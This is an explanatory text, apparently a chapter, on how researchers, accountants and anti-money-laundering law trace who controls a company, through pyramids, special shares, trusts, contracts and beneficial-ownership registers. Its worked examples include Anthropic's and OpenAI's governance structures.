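The factor (1 − α)/α is the largest loss of value that a controller will accept for each extra dollar of private benefit. It is 0.67 for an owner with 60% of the profits, 1 at 50%, 9 at 10% and 12.9 at Ana's 7.2%.

Suppose Cedar needs new machines and could buy them from the best supplier or from a firm that Ana owns outright. Buying from her firm would bring her an extra $1 million. Because she receives only 7.2% of Cedar's profits, she comes out ahead as long as the purchase destroys less than $12.9 million of value. At that limit, Cedar's shareholders lose $13.9 million, and her share of the loss is $1 million, which cancels her gain. An owner with 60% of Cedar would come out ahead only if the purchase destroyed less than about $667,000.

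The same factor applies when a company decides whether to sell part of its business. If Ana's private benefits from one of Cedar's divisions are worth 5% of the division's value, she will refuse any price less than 64% above that value. If she received half of the profits, she would accept a price 5% above it. Bebchuk and colleagues therefore expect companies with such controllers to grow too large and to keep cash that they should pay out.

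Selling control itself can be even harder. In some legal systems, a buyer must offer all shareholders the same terms as the controller. Take a company worth $100 million, half of it in private benefits, whose controller has 20% of the cash-flow rights. Control is worth $60 million to the controller, who gets the $50 million in private benefits and a fifth of the other $50 million. A buyer would have to pay $60 million for the controller's fifth of the shares and offer the same price per share to everyone else, for a total of $300 million. The purchase makes sense only if the company would be worth at least that much to the buyer.

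These results show what a controller would want to do if nothing prevented it. Ana can't buy overpriced machines if a court would stop her, and she may not want to if she hopes to sell shares again later. Bebchuk and colleagues acknowledge both limits. They also assume that no one can remove the controller, but Ana can be removed.

Dennis Sheehan, a finance professor who commented on their chapter, doubted that the costs were large in practice. He and Holderness had found that American majority shareholders often hold 60%, 70% or 80% of a company, although 50.1% would give them control. There was also little systematic evidence that they exploited the other shareholders. Sheehan added that people who buy shares in a company with unequal votes probably pay less to allow for the risk. The discount protects those buyers by shifting the expected loss to the founder who sells the shares, but the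 founder may still make the bad decisions that cause it.

### Lower share prices in East Asia

The model could explain why East Asian companies were worth less where the largest owner's control exceeded their cash-flow rights. Claessens and colleagues measured this discount by comparing the market value of each company's assets with their book value. They allowed for sales growth, investment, age, size and industry, and measured control by the weakest-link rule.

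A company whose gap between control and cash-flow rights was one standard deviation above the average had a value about 5% lower. A company with the same gap but cash-flow rights one standard deviation higher had a value about 6% higher. On these estimates, Cedar's market-to-book ratio would be 0.3 to 0.4 lower with Ana in control than with an owner who had 30% of both the votes and the profits. This is a substantial difference, since the average ratio was about 1.4. But a company like Cedar could easily be an exception, because the whole model explained only 7% of the variation in value.

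The discount appeared mainly where the gap was wide, and was small and statistically insignificant where the gap was below about 15 percentage points. The estimated effect was negative in all eight economies, but significant only in Hong Kong, Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand. It was clearest where families were in control, weaker for states and insignificant for widely held companies or banks. Claessens and colleagues also tested pyramids, cross-holdings and dual-class shares separately. All three were associated with lower company values, but none significantly.

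These results only partly fit the model. Once a controller is secure, the factor (1 − α)/α depends on cash-flow rights alone, so extra votes should make no difference. Yet among owners with equal cash-flow rights, ten more percentage points of control were associated with a ratio about 0.10 lower. Perhaps many of these owners were not secure, and more votes allowed them to take more.

Claessens and colleagues considered whether owners who think their shares are overpriced might sell some of their cash-flow rights and keep control. When the price later fell, the company would have both a low value and a wide gap between control and cash-flow rights, but the gap would not have caused the low value. They thought this unlikely because ownership in the region changes slowly. A harder problem for a comparison at a single date is that families may choose which businesses to own through a pyramid.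 If they choose the ones that would have been worth less anyway, the discount is weak evidence that separation lowers value.

### A way to pay for the next company

*A Theory of Pyramidal Ownership and Family Business Groups* (2006), by Heitor Almeida and Daniel Wolfenzon, argues that a family builds a pyramid because it needs money for a new company, and that the separation of control from profit is a by-product.

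For example, suppose Ana wants to found a company called Elm at a cost of $100 million. Elm will be worth $110 million, but everyone expects her to take $30 million of that as private benefits, which leaves $80 million for the shareholders. Ana owns 60% of Alder, which has $60 million in cash. If Alder pays out the cash, Ana receives $36 million and has to raise the other $64 million from outsiders, who will want 80% of Elm's shares in return. She could easily lose control. If Alder invests the $60 million itself, outsiders have to supply only $40 million and will want half of the shares, which leaves Alder with the other half.

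Elm's outside investors get shares worth what they paid. But Alder has paid $60 million for shares worth $40 million, and its small shareholders bear 40% of the $20 million loss, or $8 million. Ana bears the other $12 million but takes $30 million from Elm, for a net gain of $18 million. Elm adds $10 million to total wealth, and without the pyramid Ana might never have founded it.

*Family Business Groups around the World* (Masulis, Pham and Zein, 2011) covers 28,635 listed companies in 45 countries, mostly with data for 2002. In the average country, 19% of listed companies belonged to a family group, meaning a set of listed companies controlled by one family. About two-thirds of the groups were pyramids, and in the rest the family owned its stake in each company directly. Pyramids were more common where low savings or political instability made capital harder to raise. Weak investor protection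 was not significantly linked to how common family groups or pyramids were.

Like earlier researchers, Masulis and colleagues found that companies in groups were worth less, relative to their assets, than independent companies. But within the same pyramid, companies lower down were worth more by this measure than those above them, even though the family had a smaller claim on their profits. Companies at the bottom were younger and riskier than those at the top and invested more. The rise in value was strongest for the bottom companies that invested most. Value was also higher where the company directly above held a larger stake. Dual-class shares and cross-holdings, which add votes but bring in little or no money, were associated with lower value.

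The rise in value could be consistent with the model of Bebchuk and colleagues, even though the controller's incentive to divert money is strongest at the bottom. Ana's new company shows how. Elm's shareholders own $80 million for the $100 million put into it, or 80 cents on the dollar. Alder owns $40 million for the $60 million it put in, or 67 cents. Value rises down the chain even though Ana takes $30 million out of the company at the bottom, because some of the cost falls on Alder's shareholders. Masulis and colleagues say that their results are compatible with diversion.

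Accounting could produce the same pattern. Claessens and colleagues explain that some parent companies put all of a subsidiary's assets on their own books even if they own only half of its shares. The parent's market value reflects only that half, so companies near the top look cheaper than they are. Masulis and colleagues repeated their comparison without the countries whose rules allow this for stakes below 75%, and got similar results.

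Masulis and colleagues also repeated their comparison for the countries that earlier researchers had studied, and value rose down the chain in nearly all of those samples too. The two sets of findings therefore differ mainly because the researchers compared different kinds of companies. Claessens and colleagues compared companies with different owners, some in groups and some not, so their discount could reflect differences between the businesses. Masulis and colleagues compared companies with the same owner, which removes differences between families but not between companies within a group. For example, a young company with large investment plans may be worth more than its parent wherever it sits in the chain.

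Companies that join groups may differ from those that don't, so Masulis and colleagues jointly estimated which companies join and how membership relates to value. In this model, group membership was associated with higher rather than lower value. The model assumes that a company's own risk, apart from market-wide movements, affects whether it joins a group but is otherwise unrelated to its value. This assumption is hard to accept because risky companies are often young and growing, and investors value growth. Masulis and colleagues controlled for past growth and called the evidence preliminary. A simpler method, which matched group companies with similar independent ones, reduced the discount and in some versions made it insignificant.

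None of these studies shows what would happen to Cedar if Ana's claim on its profits rose from 7.2% to 30% and nothing else changed. To find out, researchers would need to study owners whose claims changed for reasons unrelated to the business, such as a new law or an inheritance. Later studies have at least followed groups through particular events. *Why Do Family Business Groups Expand by Creating New Public Firms?* (Masulis, Pham and Zein, 2017) uses data from 44 countries and finds that groups finance projects that outsiders are reluctant to fund, then later sell shares in them to the public. *Crises as Opportunities for Growth* compares crises with normal times and reports an advantage for group companies only in emerging markets, where their independent rivals have chronic trouble raising money.

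## Control that does not come from owning shares

So far, Ana's power over Cedar has come from votes attached to ordinary shares. Suppose Cedar's charter created one extra share for someone called Finn. The share carries no claim on profits and no vote on general matters, but it lets Finn fill four of the seven seats on Cedar's board, a majority. Birch would still own 40% of Cedar, so every method described above would trace control to Ana or stop somewhere below her, and none would identify Finn.

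### Shares that elect directors

Delaware's General Corporation Law allows such a share because it lets a charter give any class of stock the right to elect one or more directors. In a well-known version at The New York Times Company, a family trust holds most of the Class B shares, which elect about 70% of the directors, and the publicly traded Class A shares elect the rest. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares that company's shares with those of Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models and went public in November 2026.

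Anthropic has five classes of share. The table draws on Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and on final prospectus figures given in Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*.

| Class | Holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other investors | Yes | Together 49.9% of the general vote |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Same as Class A | None on general matters |
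| F | A company belonging to seven co-founders | None | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects three of seven directors |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects and removes the other four directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Certain limited matters only |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five trustees, who have no financial interest in Anthropic and are supposed to help the company balance profit against its stated purpose of developing AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the original design, in which the trust would elect one of five directors at first and three eventually. According to Zinner, it has had the right to elect four of seven since February 2026. The directors it has chosen include Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug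 company Novartis, whose appointment Anthropic announced in April.

Nobody owns the trust, so a search for its owners finds nothing. Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees. The sitting trustees now choose new ones by majority vote, after giving notice to a committee of Anthropic's board, and they can renew their one-year terms without limit. This is a little like Dana's loop, where the people in charge controlled the votes that could remove them. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes the legal scholar Kevin Frazier, who called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts" on the trustees' character.

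The trust's power over the board is also limited. One of its four seats needs an additional approval, so someone else may be able to hold the trust to three of the seven directors. A vacancy can have the same effect. When *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) described the board in early October, one of the trust's seats had been empty since May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and under the charter then in force the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could normally break a tie.

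Anthropic's trustees have no authority over the company's daily management or strategy, according to the filing described in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They choose directors, who supervise the executives running the company. Frazier had seen no explicit requirement that the executives defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.

It may also be possible to overrule the trust. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of investors could terminate it. loops found no such power in the charter at the time and guessed that it was in the trust agreement, which was not yet public. After the October filing, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust, but that the trust would run Anthropic once enough founders had left. These accounts rely on different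 documents from different months, and Mowshowitz's, the latest, is the better guide to the company that went public. If it is right, a record of who controls Anthropic should be dated and state who still works there.

Any four of the seven founders can decide how to vote the founders' share (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If no majority agrees, its votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders.

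The weakest-link rule gives four different answers for Anthropic, depending on the data and the threshold:

| Data entered | 10% threshold | 20% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Shares of capital | Amazon with 14.6%, just ahead of Google with 13.4% | Nobody |
| General votes | Seven founders, tied at 14.3% each | The founders' company |

Amazon does not control Anthropic, because its shares have no vote on general matters. The founders' company is a better candidate, and Anthropic calls itself a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. But the general vote elects only three directors, and the trust is not in the table.

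To detect the trust's control, a researcher would have to record how many directors each holder can appoint or remove, and whether anyone else must agree. By that count, the trust has 57% of the seats on Anthropic's board and the founders' company has 43%. The researcher should still count shareholder votes, because a merger normally needs the approval of both the board and the shareholders, so the founders could block one that the trust's directors supported. The trust has the stronger position when the board chooses a chief executive, if its seats are full and its directors agree with each other.

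### Foundations with a company to run

A foundation can hold shares in a company but has no shareholders, so an ownership search ends there, often correctly. The Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark holds about 28% of the capital of the drug maker Novo Nordisk but about 77% of the votes, because its shares include some with extra votes. In October 2025, after a disagreement with the foundation, the company's chair and six other directors announced that they would leave. The foundation's chair became chair of the company's board the next month. Ordinary tracing easily identifies the foundation as the controller, but it doesn't identify the people who choose the foundation's board.

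The OpenAI Foundation's control is hard to find from shareholdings alone. The foundation is the nonprofit parent of the business that makes ChatGPT. That business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, when Microsoft held roughly 27% of it. According to Stokel-Walker, the foundation holds 26% but can appoint and remove all its directors. A memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general confirms this power.

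On those figures, both holders pass a 20% threshold. Microsoft has no controlling shareholder, so a researcher who treated stakes as votes and picked the larger holder would name Microsoft as the ultimate controller of OpenAI. At a 30% threshold the company would have no controller. Neither answer is close, since Microsoft can't remove a single director and the foundation can remove them all. (The rule would get the right name if Microsoft's stake fell below 26%, but for the wrong reason.)

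The foundation also has a power that does not depend on the board. Its Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's safety thresholds. Ordinarily, though, the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone designated in his place decides whether a model is safe enough to release. A tracing record would therefore need a separate entry for this veto, because the committee can use it to stop a release but not to choose a product or set a budget.

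It is less clear how independently the foundation can use these powers, because many of its directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for such people "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." Two arrangements partly address this problem. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board as a non-voting observer.

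The arrangement could also change. One critic told Fortune in June that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the October 2025 agreement to make a share offering easier. In mid-November 2026, Stokel-Walker reported that the foundation still controlled the whole board.

### Control by contract

Many Chinese internet companies have foreign investors although Chinese law restricts foreign ownership in their industry. They manage this with a structure called a variable interest entity, which usually works as follows:

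1. Foreign investors buy shares in a holding company, often in the Cayman Islands.
2. The holding company owns a subsidiary in China, usually through another company in Hong Kong.
3. The subsidiary signs contracts with a separate Chinese company that has the licences and runs the restricted business. Chinese citizens, often including the founder, are the registered owners of that company.
4. Under the contracts, the operating company pays most of its profits to the subsidiary as fees. Its registered owners sign over their votes, pledge their shares as security and give the subsidiary an option to buy them.

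In the share register, the founder and the other citizens own all of the operating company, but nearly all of its profits and votes belong to the subsidiary by contract. A tracing method that uses only the register would miss the subsidiary's link to the operating company. To include it, a researcher would have to record the subsidiary's votes and claim on profits as contractual, and also record the registered owners.

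The registered owners matter because they could break the contract. The subsidiary would then have to enforce it in a Chinese court, which might find that its purpose was to evade the limits on foreign ownership. In 2011, Yahoo, which held about 43% of the Alibaba group, disclosed that the payment business Alipay had moved from the group to a company controlled by Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma. Ma said the rules for payment licences made this necessary. Yahoo said it learned of the transfer only afterwards. Checking the share register would have given better warning than reading the contracts.

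A proxy is a contract that lets someone else vote a shareholder's shares. In *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, Rijo (2026) reports that documents filed with the share offering include proxies given to Dario Amodei by two charities that own shares in Anthropic. The charities can't revoke these proxies, but they keep their claim on the profits, so a researcher should assign only the votes to Amodei.

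Lenders and suppliers can also acquire influence by contract. Anthropic's agreements with its suppliers set out when it can draw on their financing, which delivery milestones trigger payments, and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Zinner notes that the existence of these rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company. Such rights normally limit what a company can do but don't let the supplier decide what it does, so treating each one as control would mean that a large company has dozens of controllers.

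### Managers and the shareholders who don't turn up

The management control that Means described still exists. A company's board normally nominates the candidates for its own seats, and the company pays to collect shareholders' votes for them. Under Delaware's default rule, the candidates with the most votes win, so an unopposed candidate can win with a single vote. Many large companies require a director who fails to win a majority to offer to resign, but the other directors often decide whether to accept.

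Shareholders can still replace the board by nominating rivals and winning a contest, as Rockefeller did. Until someone tries, it is hard to tell whether the managers have control or the shareholders are simply content. Most tracing studies classify both kinds of company as widely held. A fuller record would show who nominates the directors, who can call a meeting, and whether anyone has won a contest against the board. These facts would distinguish a board that shareholders can realistically remove from one that effectively chooses its own successors, although they wouldn't measure control as a percentage.

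Managers can prevail even over someone who has a clear right to dismiss them. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, but he was back in four days after employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure. Most of the directors who had removed him left. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but the company would not have kept working without him, and ownership records would not have shown that.

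This case is unusual because few employees can threaten to leave together for a rival that wants them all. It still suggests a check for any tracing method, which is to ask whether the person at the top has ever removed a manager who wanted to stay, and whether the removal lasted.

### Voting other people's shares

An index fund owns the shares it invests in, and its investors have a claim on what those shares earn. The company that manages the fund usually decides how to vote the shares. Its annual fee may be less than 0.1% of the fund's value, so its voting power far exceeds its financial interest in the companies. The fund's board can replace the manager but rarely does. Investors can sell their stake in the fund, but selling doesn't give them any of its votes.

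The two versions of the Network Power Index that ranked BlackRock so differently both leave out the people whose money is in the funds. A better record would list separately the fund that owns the shares, the investors who receive the profits, the manager who votes, and anyone who can take the votes back. The last of these has become more important since BlackRock and Vanguard began letting some of their investors choose a voting policy.

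Control also requires more than votes. An asset manager with 8% of a company's votes seldom nominates directors, and American disclosure rules discourage it from trying. Large shareholders who don't seek to influence control can file a short disclosure form, and in 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission's staff warned that an asset manager could lose the right to use it by tying its votes for directors to specific demands. BlackRock and Vanguard briefly paused their meetings with companies in response. Several asset managers together may have enough votes to decide a contest between a company's management and a rival, and they often do decide it, but they are choosing between the two sides rather than directing the company themselves.

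### What accountants ask instead

Accountants have to solve a similar problem when they decide which companies belong in a group's accounts. IFRS 10, the international standard on consolidated financial statements, has no percentage threshold. It says that an investor controls a company only if all three of these conditions hold:

- The investor has power over the company, meaning existing rights that let it direct the relevant activities. These are the activities that most affect the company's returns, such as developing products, buying and selling goods, or raising money.
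- The investor's own returns vary with the company's performance.
- The investor can use its power to affect those returns.

Voting rights often settle the first condition, but other rights can too, such as the right to appoint or remove the people who direct the relevant activities. An accountant would therefore start by asking what the company does and who decides it, whereas the weakest-link rule starts with the size of each stake. Rights that only protect their holder, such as a lender's right to seize assets after a default, don't count as power.

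The standard also covers investors with less than half of the votes. In one of its examples, an investor with 48% has power because thousands of others hold the rest, none with more than 1%. In another, an investor with 35% does not, because shareholders with 75% of the votes took part in recent meetings, and 35 is less than half of 75. An accountant deciding whether Alder has power over Birch would check whether attendance at Birch's past meetings was low enough for Alder's 30% to be a majority of the votes cast.

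Contracts can also give control. A subsidiary consolidates a Chinese operating company in which it owns no shares if its contracts with the company give it power over the business and most of the profits. Under the standard, a fund manager that acts as an agent for the investors, rather than mainly for itself, does not control the fund. In the standard's examples, a manager that owns 2% of a fund is an agent, but one that owns 20%, charges a similar fee and can be removed only for breach of contract is not.

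Applied to OpenAI, this test gives a much better answer than the weakest-link rule. The foundation can replace every director, it has 26% of the equity, and its choice of directors affects what that equity is worth. It meets all three conditions and Microsoft fails the first. (OpenAI is an American company, so American accounting rules would normally apply. They ask similar questions, and Microsoft has treated its stake as an investment rather than consolidating OpenAI as a subsidiary.)

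Anthropic is a harder case. The trust has a good claim to power because it elects most of the directors, though this is disputable while a seat is vacant or needs someone else's approval. But its share has no economic rights, so it seems to fail the second condition and therefore the third. The founders' special share also has no economic rights and elects only a minority of the board. Under IFRS 10, therefore, perhaps neither body controls Anthropic, even though Popular AI notes that together they can elect every director.

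The second condition makes sense in accounts, which are meant to show investors a group's assets and profits. It works badly for a trust designed to hold power without receiving profits. The equivalent standard for public bodies, IPSAS 35, also counts non-financial benefits, such as progress towards the controlling body's own objectives, and the trust might meet that version of the condition. A researcher trying to find out who is in charge could use the first condition alone, but would still have to decide whether choosing Anthropic's directors amounts to directing its research.

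## How the law identifies the human behind a company

Researchers can stop tracing at a bank, a foundation or a widely held company, but money laundering investigators need to reach a human, because they can't question or arrest a holding company. The law calls this human the beneficial owner.

The international standard comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering and checks whether countries follow them. Under its Recommendation 24, governments should be able to find out who owns and controls companies. FATF's *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership for Legal Persons*, from March 2023, defines a beneficial owner as a natural person (a human being) who ultimately owns or controls a company. A company can have several beneficial owners. Countries may use an ownership threshold of up to 25%, but someone below the threshold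 who controls the company in another way is still a beneficial owner.

FATF's guidance covers indirect stakes but gives no formula for calculating them. A country could multiply the stakes along a chain or test each link separately. The European Union and Britain have chosen different methods, which can give different answers for the same company.

### Multiplying stakes and testing links

The EU's 2024 anti-money-laundering regulation, published on EUR-Lex, applies from July 2027. It has three ways of finding a beneficial owner through shareholdings:

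1. **Ownership.** Multiply the stakes along each chain from a person to the company, and add up the chains. The person qualifies with 25% or more of the shares, votes or profits.
2. **Control.** Look for a person who has 50% plus one of the shares or votes at every level of the chain.
3. **A mixture of the two.** Look for a person who controls a company that directly owns at least 25% of the target, or who owns at least 25% of a company that controls the target.

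By the first method, Ana has 7.2% of Cedar, far below 25%. Under the second, the chain runs from Ana to Alder, where she has 60%, and stops there because Alder has only 30% of Birch. The third method doesn't identify her either, because although Birch directly owns 40% of Cedar, Ana doesn't control Birch through majority stakes. Even if Birch controlled Cedar, her 18% share of Birch would be too small.

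The third method does make Ana a beneficial owner of Birch. She controls Alder, and Alder directly owns 30% of Birch, so it doesn't matter that her own share of Birch's profits is below 25%.

Under Britain's *Companies Act 2006*, a person can qualify as a "person with significant control", the British term for a beneficial owner, by holding more than 25% of a company's shares or votes. Shares held through other companies count in full, with no multiplying of stakes along the chain, if the person has a majority stake in the first company, that company has a majority stake in the next, and so on down to the one that holds the shares. This is close to La Porta and colleagues' last-link rule, with a threshold of one half for every link except the last. Ana qualifies for Birch because she has a majority of Alder, so Alder's 30% of Birch counts as hers. She doesn't qualify for Cedar, because Alder's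 30% isn't a majority stake in Birch. Birketts' *Guidance note for complex corporate structures* explains that the chain breaks at any link above the last that lacks a majority stake.

The two laws can produce different results even for simple companies. If four people each own exactly 25% of a company, all four are beneficial owners under the EU regulation, but none qualifies under the British shareholding test. If someone owns 40% of each of three holding companies, which together own all of a fourth company, the EU method attributes 40% of the fourth company to that person, while the British method attributes none of it because 40% is not a majority stake in any of the three.

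Germany currently uses a method much like Britain's. According to Deloitte Legal, it requires more than 50% at each level of the structure and bans multiplying stakes from different levels. The EU regulation will therefore change who counts as an owner in Germany. JD Supra's *Changes in Beneficial Ownership rules under the new EU Anti-Money Laundering Regulation* calls the new calculation a significant change for companies with several tiers of owners.

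### Half or more, with no questions about control

American sanctions law starts with a list of people and extends their sanctions to companies they own. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the US Treasury, freezes the property of the people it lists and generally forbids Americans to deal with them. Its 50% rule applies the same restrictions to any company in which sanctioned people together own half or more.

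The rule applies to one link of the chain at a time. A company that meets the test is itself treated as sanctioned, so its whole stake in the next company counts. If a sanctioned person owns 50% of one company, which owns 50% of another, both companies are treated as sanctioned, although the person has a claim on only 25% of the second company's profits.

If OFAC sanctioned Ana, the sanctions would cover Alder but not Birch or Cedar. They would also cover Birch if another sanctioned person owned 20% of it, because that stake and Alder's 30% add up to half. Cedar would still not be covered, since Birch owns only 40% of it. OFAC adds the stakes together even if the two owners don't know each other, whereas British law combines two holders' shares only if they have agreed in advance to use them together.

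The table compares the tests, leaving aside any control that doesn't come from the size of a shareholding.

| Test | Needed at the last link | Needed at each link above | Does it connect Ana to Birch? | Does it connect Ana to Cedar? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, ownership | 25% after multiplying | No minimum | No (18%) | No (7.2%) |
| EU, control | 50% plus one | 50% plus one | No | No |
| EU, control of a direct owner | 25% | 50% plus one | Yes | No |
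| UK register | More than 25% | A majority | Yes | No |
| US sanctions | 50% | 50% | No | No |
| Researchers' threshold | 20% | 20% | Yes | Yes |

None of the legal ownership tests connects Ana to Cedar. The EU regulation lets the European Commission lower the 25% threshold for types of company with a higher risk of money laundering, normally to 15% or less, but her 7.2% would still fall below 15%. This gap may matter less for the law's original purpose, because someone who wants to hide stolen money in a company is unlikely to give strangers 92.8% of the profits. It matters much more to anyone who uses the same records to find out who runs large companies with many investors.

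The sanctions rule has the advantage that a bank can apply it using only arithmetic. According to the American law firm Davis Polk, OFAC weakened that advantage in March 2026 with guidance on sham transactions. The guidance lists warning signs such as a transfer to a relative, a transfer close to the date of the sanctions, and a sanctioned person's continued involvement. If Ana gave her brother 11% of Alder the week before OFAC sanctioned her, she would have 49% and Alder would pass the arithmetic test. Under the guidance, a bank would also have to ask whether she still decided what happened to her brother's shares.

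Davis Polk argues that the guidance replaces a clear rule with a judgement about all the circumstances and doesn't explain how to clear a company that shows a warning sign. It also reports that OFAC had penalized firms that dealt with a trust in which a sanctioned person owned less than half, even though the firms had relied on legal advice based on the published rule. These are reasonable complaints from a firm whose clients want certainty. But OFAC has not withdrawn the 50% rule, and a rule that looked only at ownership was easy to evade by transferring shares to a friend.

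The US Commerce Department adopted a similar test for exports in September 2025. Its Bureau of Industry and Security keeps lists of foreign companies that need a licence to receive certain American goods and technology. The new rule extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. The bureau suspended the rule for a year in November 2025, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the trade truce between the two countries. During the suspension, a listed company's subsidiary doesn't automatically face the same restrictions if it is a separate legal entity, so a majority stake that brings a subsidiary under sanctions may not bring it under export restrictions.

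### Control by other means

Both European laws also cover control that doesn't depend on the size of a shareholding. Finn's special share lets him appoint four of Cedar's seven directors. Both laws treat the right to appoint or remove a majority of the board as control, so he is a beneficial owner under the EU regulation and a person with significant control under the British act, though the American 50% rule would not cover him.

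The EU regulation defines control as the ability to exercise significant influence over a company and impose relevant decisions on it. Besides rights over the board, the means of control include a majority of the votes, certain veto rights, and power over decisions to distribute profits or move assets. Voting agreements, family relationships and nominees may also give control, depending on the circumstances. FATF adds loans whose conditions let the lender control the company, but notes that a bank rarely gains control just by lending money.

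Under the British government's *Statutory guidance on the meaning of “significant influence or control” over companies* (2026), a person has control if they can direct a company's activities, and significant influence if they can ensure that it generally does what they want. For example, someone who can appoint or remove the chief executive without consulting anyone would normally qualify. So would a founder who has few shares left but whose advice the majority shareholders almost always follow when they vote. A veto over the business plan can count, but a veto that only protects minority shareholders, such as one over winding up the company, usually doesn't.

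These provisions could connect Ana to Cedar after all. Suppose so few of Birch's small investors vote that Alder's 30% always decides who sits on the board. If this gives Alder "dominant influence or control" over Birch, British law treats Alder as having a majority stake. The chain of majority stakes from Ana to Birch is then unbroken, so she counts as holding all of Birch's 40% of Cedar. The result would be the same under the EU regulation, because Ana would control a company that directly owns more than 25% of Cedar.

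Neither law specifies how low turnout must be, or for how many years it must stay low. The EU's definition refers to a possibility, which suggests that winning every election is enough. But its list of examples refers to a right to appoint the board, which Alder does not have. Cedar would have to decide this itself from the attendance records of another company's meetings, then report the answer. A company that prefers a simple form has an incentive to conclude that Birch has no controller.

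The EU regulation identifies the people behind a foundation by their roles: the founders, the members of the management and supervisory bodies, the beneficiaries and anyone else who controls it. If the foundation controls a company or owns enough of it, these people are also the company's beneficial owners. The record for Novo Nordisk would therefore include every member of the Novo Nordisk Foundation's board, even one who is always outvoted.

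The regulation treats investment funds separately. A fund's beneficial owners include anyone who holds at least 25% of its units or can define or influence its investment policy. A fund manager with no money in the fund could therefore qualify.

### Recording the manager when there is no owner

If nobody controls Birch, Cedar may have no beneficial owner. FATF's standard then requires banks and others who check their customers to identify a senior manager and record that person in that role. This doesn't make the manager a beneficial owner, but it gives investigators someone to contact.

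The EU regulation requires a company that has exhausted the other methods of identifying a beneficial owner to state that it has none or can't determine one, and to explain why. The company must also give the details of all its senior managing officials. These are the executive members of its management body and anyone else who has executive functions and answers to that body for day-to-day management.

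British law has no such fallback. Shearman & Sterling's *Extended UK PSC Regime* (2017) explains that a company must always disclose whether it has a person with significant control. Under the statutory guidance, being a director, even the only one, is not enough to qualify. But if a company that must make its own disclosures holds the stake, the entry can name that company instead of an individual. If Cedar, Birch and Alder were all unlisted British companies, Cedar's entry would name Birch, Birch's would name Alder, and Alder's would name Ana. A reader could follow the entries to her, although she would not legally have significant control of Cedar.

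Suppose Cedar is in the EU and has no beneficial owner, and its chief executive, Greta, approves whatever an AI system proposes. The company records Greta, and the entry is correct because she has the job and answers to the board for it. But an investigator can't learn from it who decided to buy the machines or dismiss the staff. If the AI system is competent, Greta may be unable to explain those decisions either.

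Now suppose Greta leaves and Cedar gives all her work to the AI system. Cedar couldn't record the system as a senior managing official, because the regulation defines these officials as natural persons. It would still have to record any human executives on its management body, including those who had stopped making decisions. If it had none, the list of officials would be empty, and the regulation has no rule for that case. The record would contain a statement that nobody owns or controls Cedar, and no human manager to contact.

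A human might still control the company. For example, an engineer might write the AI system's instructions and change them whenever the results are disappointing, while the board accepts whatever the system does. Under the British guidance, someone outside the board who consistently directs a significant part of it has significant influence or control, and the engineer might well meet that description. The firm that supplies the system normally would not, because the guidance excludes suppliers acting under a commercial contract unless their role goes beyond what is usual. To tell these cases apart, an investigator would need to know who can change the instructions and how often they do, but none of the ownership forms collects this information.

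### How far to trust the registers

A register contains what companies report, and a dishonest owner can have it list a nominee, a person who holds shares or a directorship on another's instructions. British law treats a nominee's shares as belonging to the person behind the nominee, and the EU regulation requires nominees to disclose whom they act for, but both rules depend on someone admitting to the arrangement.

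A small hidden stake can change the result. If Ben secretly holds 21% of Birch for Alder, on top of the 30% in Alder's own name, Alder has 51% and both European laws connect Ana to Cedar. But Ben's apparent stake is below 25%, so he won't appear on the register of beneficial owners. Someone comparing the register with Birch's list of shareholders would take him for an ordinary minority investor.

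FATF distinguishes between checking that a recorded owner exists and checking that this person is the real owner. The first check needs little more than a passport. Britain began requiring it for directors and people with significant control in November 2025, which should remove many invented names. But Ben would pass with his own passport. To discover his arrangement with Alder, authorities would have to find out who paid for his shares, who receives the dividends or who tells him how to vote.

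Many company registries don't check even the basic facts. FATF reports that a number of them only store the documents they receive, and that many countries don't reliably keep the information up to date. It recommends combining registry data with records from companies and banks, and suggests that countries could have banks and authorities report discrepancies they find.

Reliable error rates are scarce because a researcher must know the true owner to recognize a false entry. The campaign group Global Witness looked for suspicious entries in the British register instead. In *The Companies We Keep* (2018), it reported that more than 335,000 companies claimed to have no person with significant control and that about 4,000 owners were listed as under the age of two. Neither figure is an error rate, because a company with five equal shareholders may truthfully report that nobody has more than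 25%, and a baby can own shares. But many of the 4,000 birth dates were probably mistyped, and a simple automatic check would have caught those errors.

Polovnikov and colleagues could not connect 355 pairs of parents and subsidiaries, 26% of the total, through the British register. Some of these gaps must be legitimate, since foreign companies in the middle of a chain don't have to file British ownership records. The figure is therefore a rough measure, and it reflects how often a trace through the register fails more than how often companies break the law.

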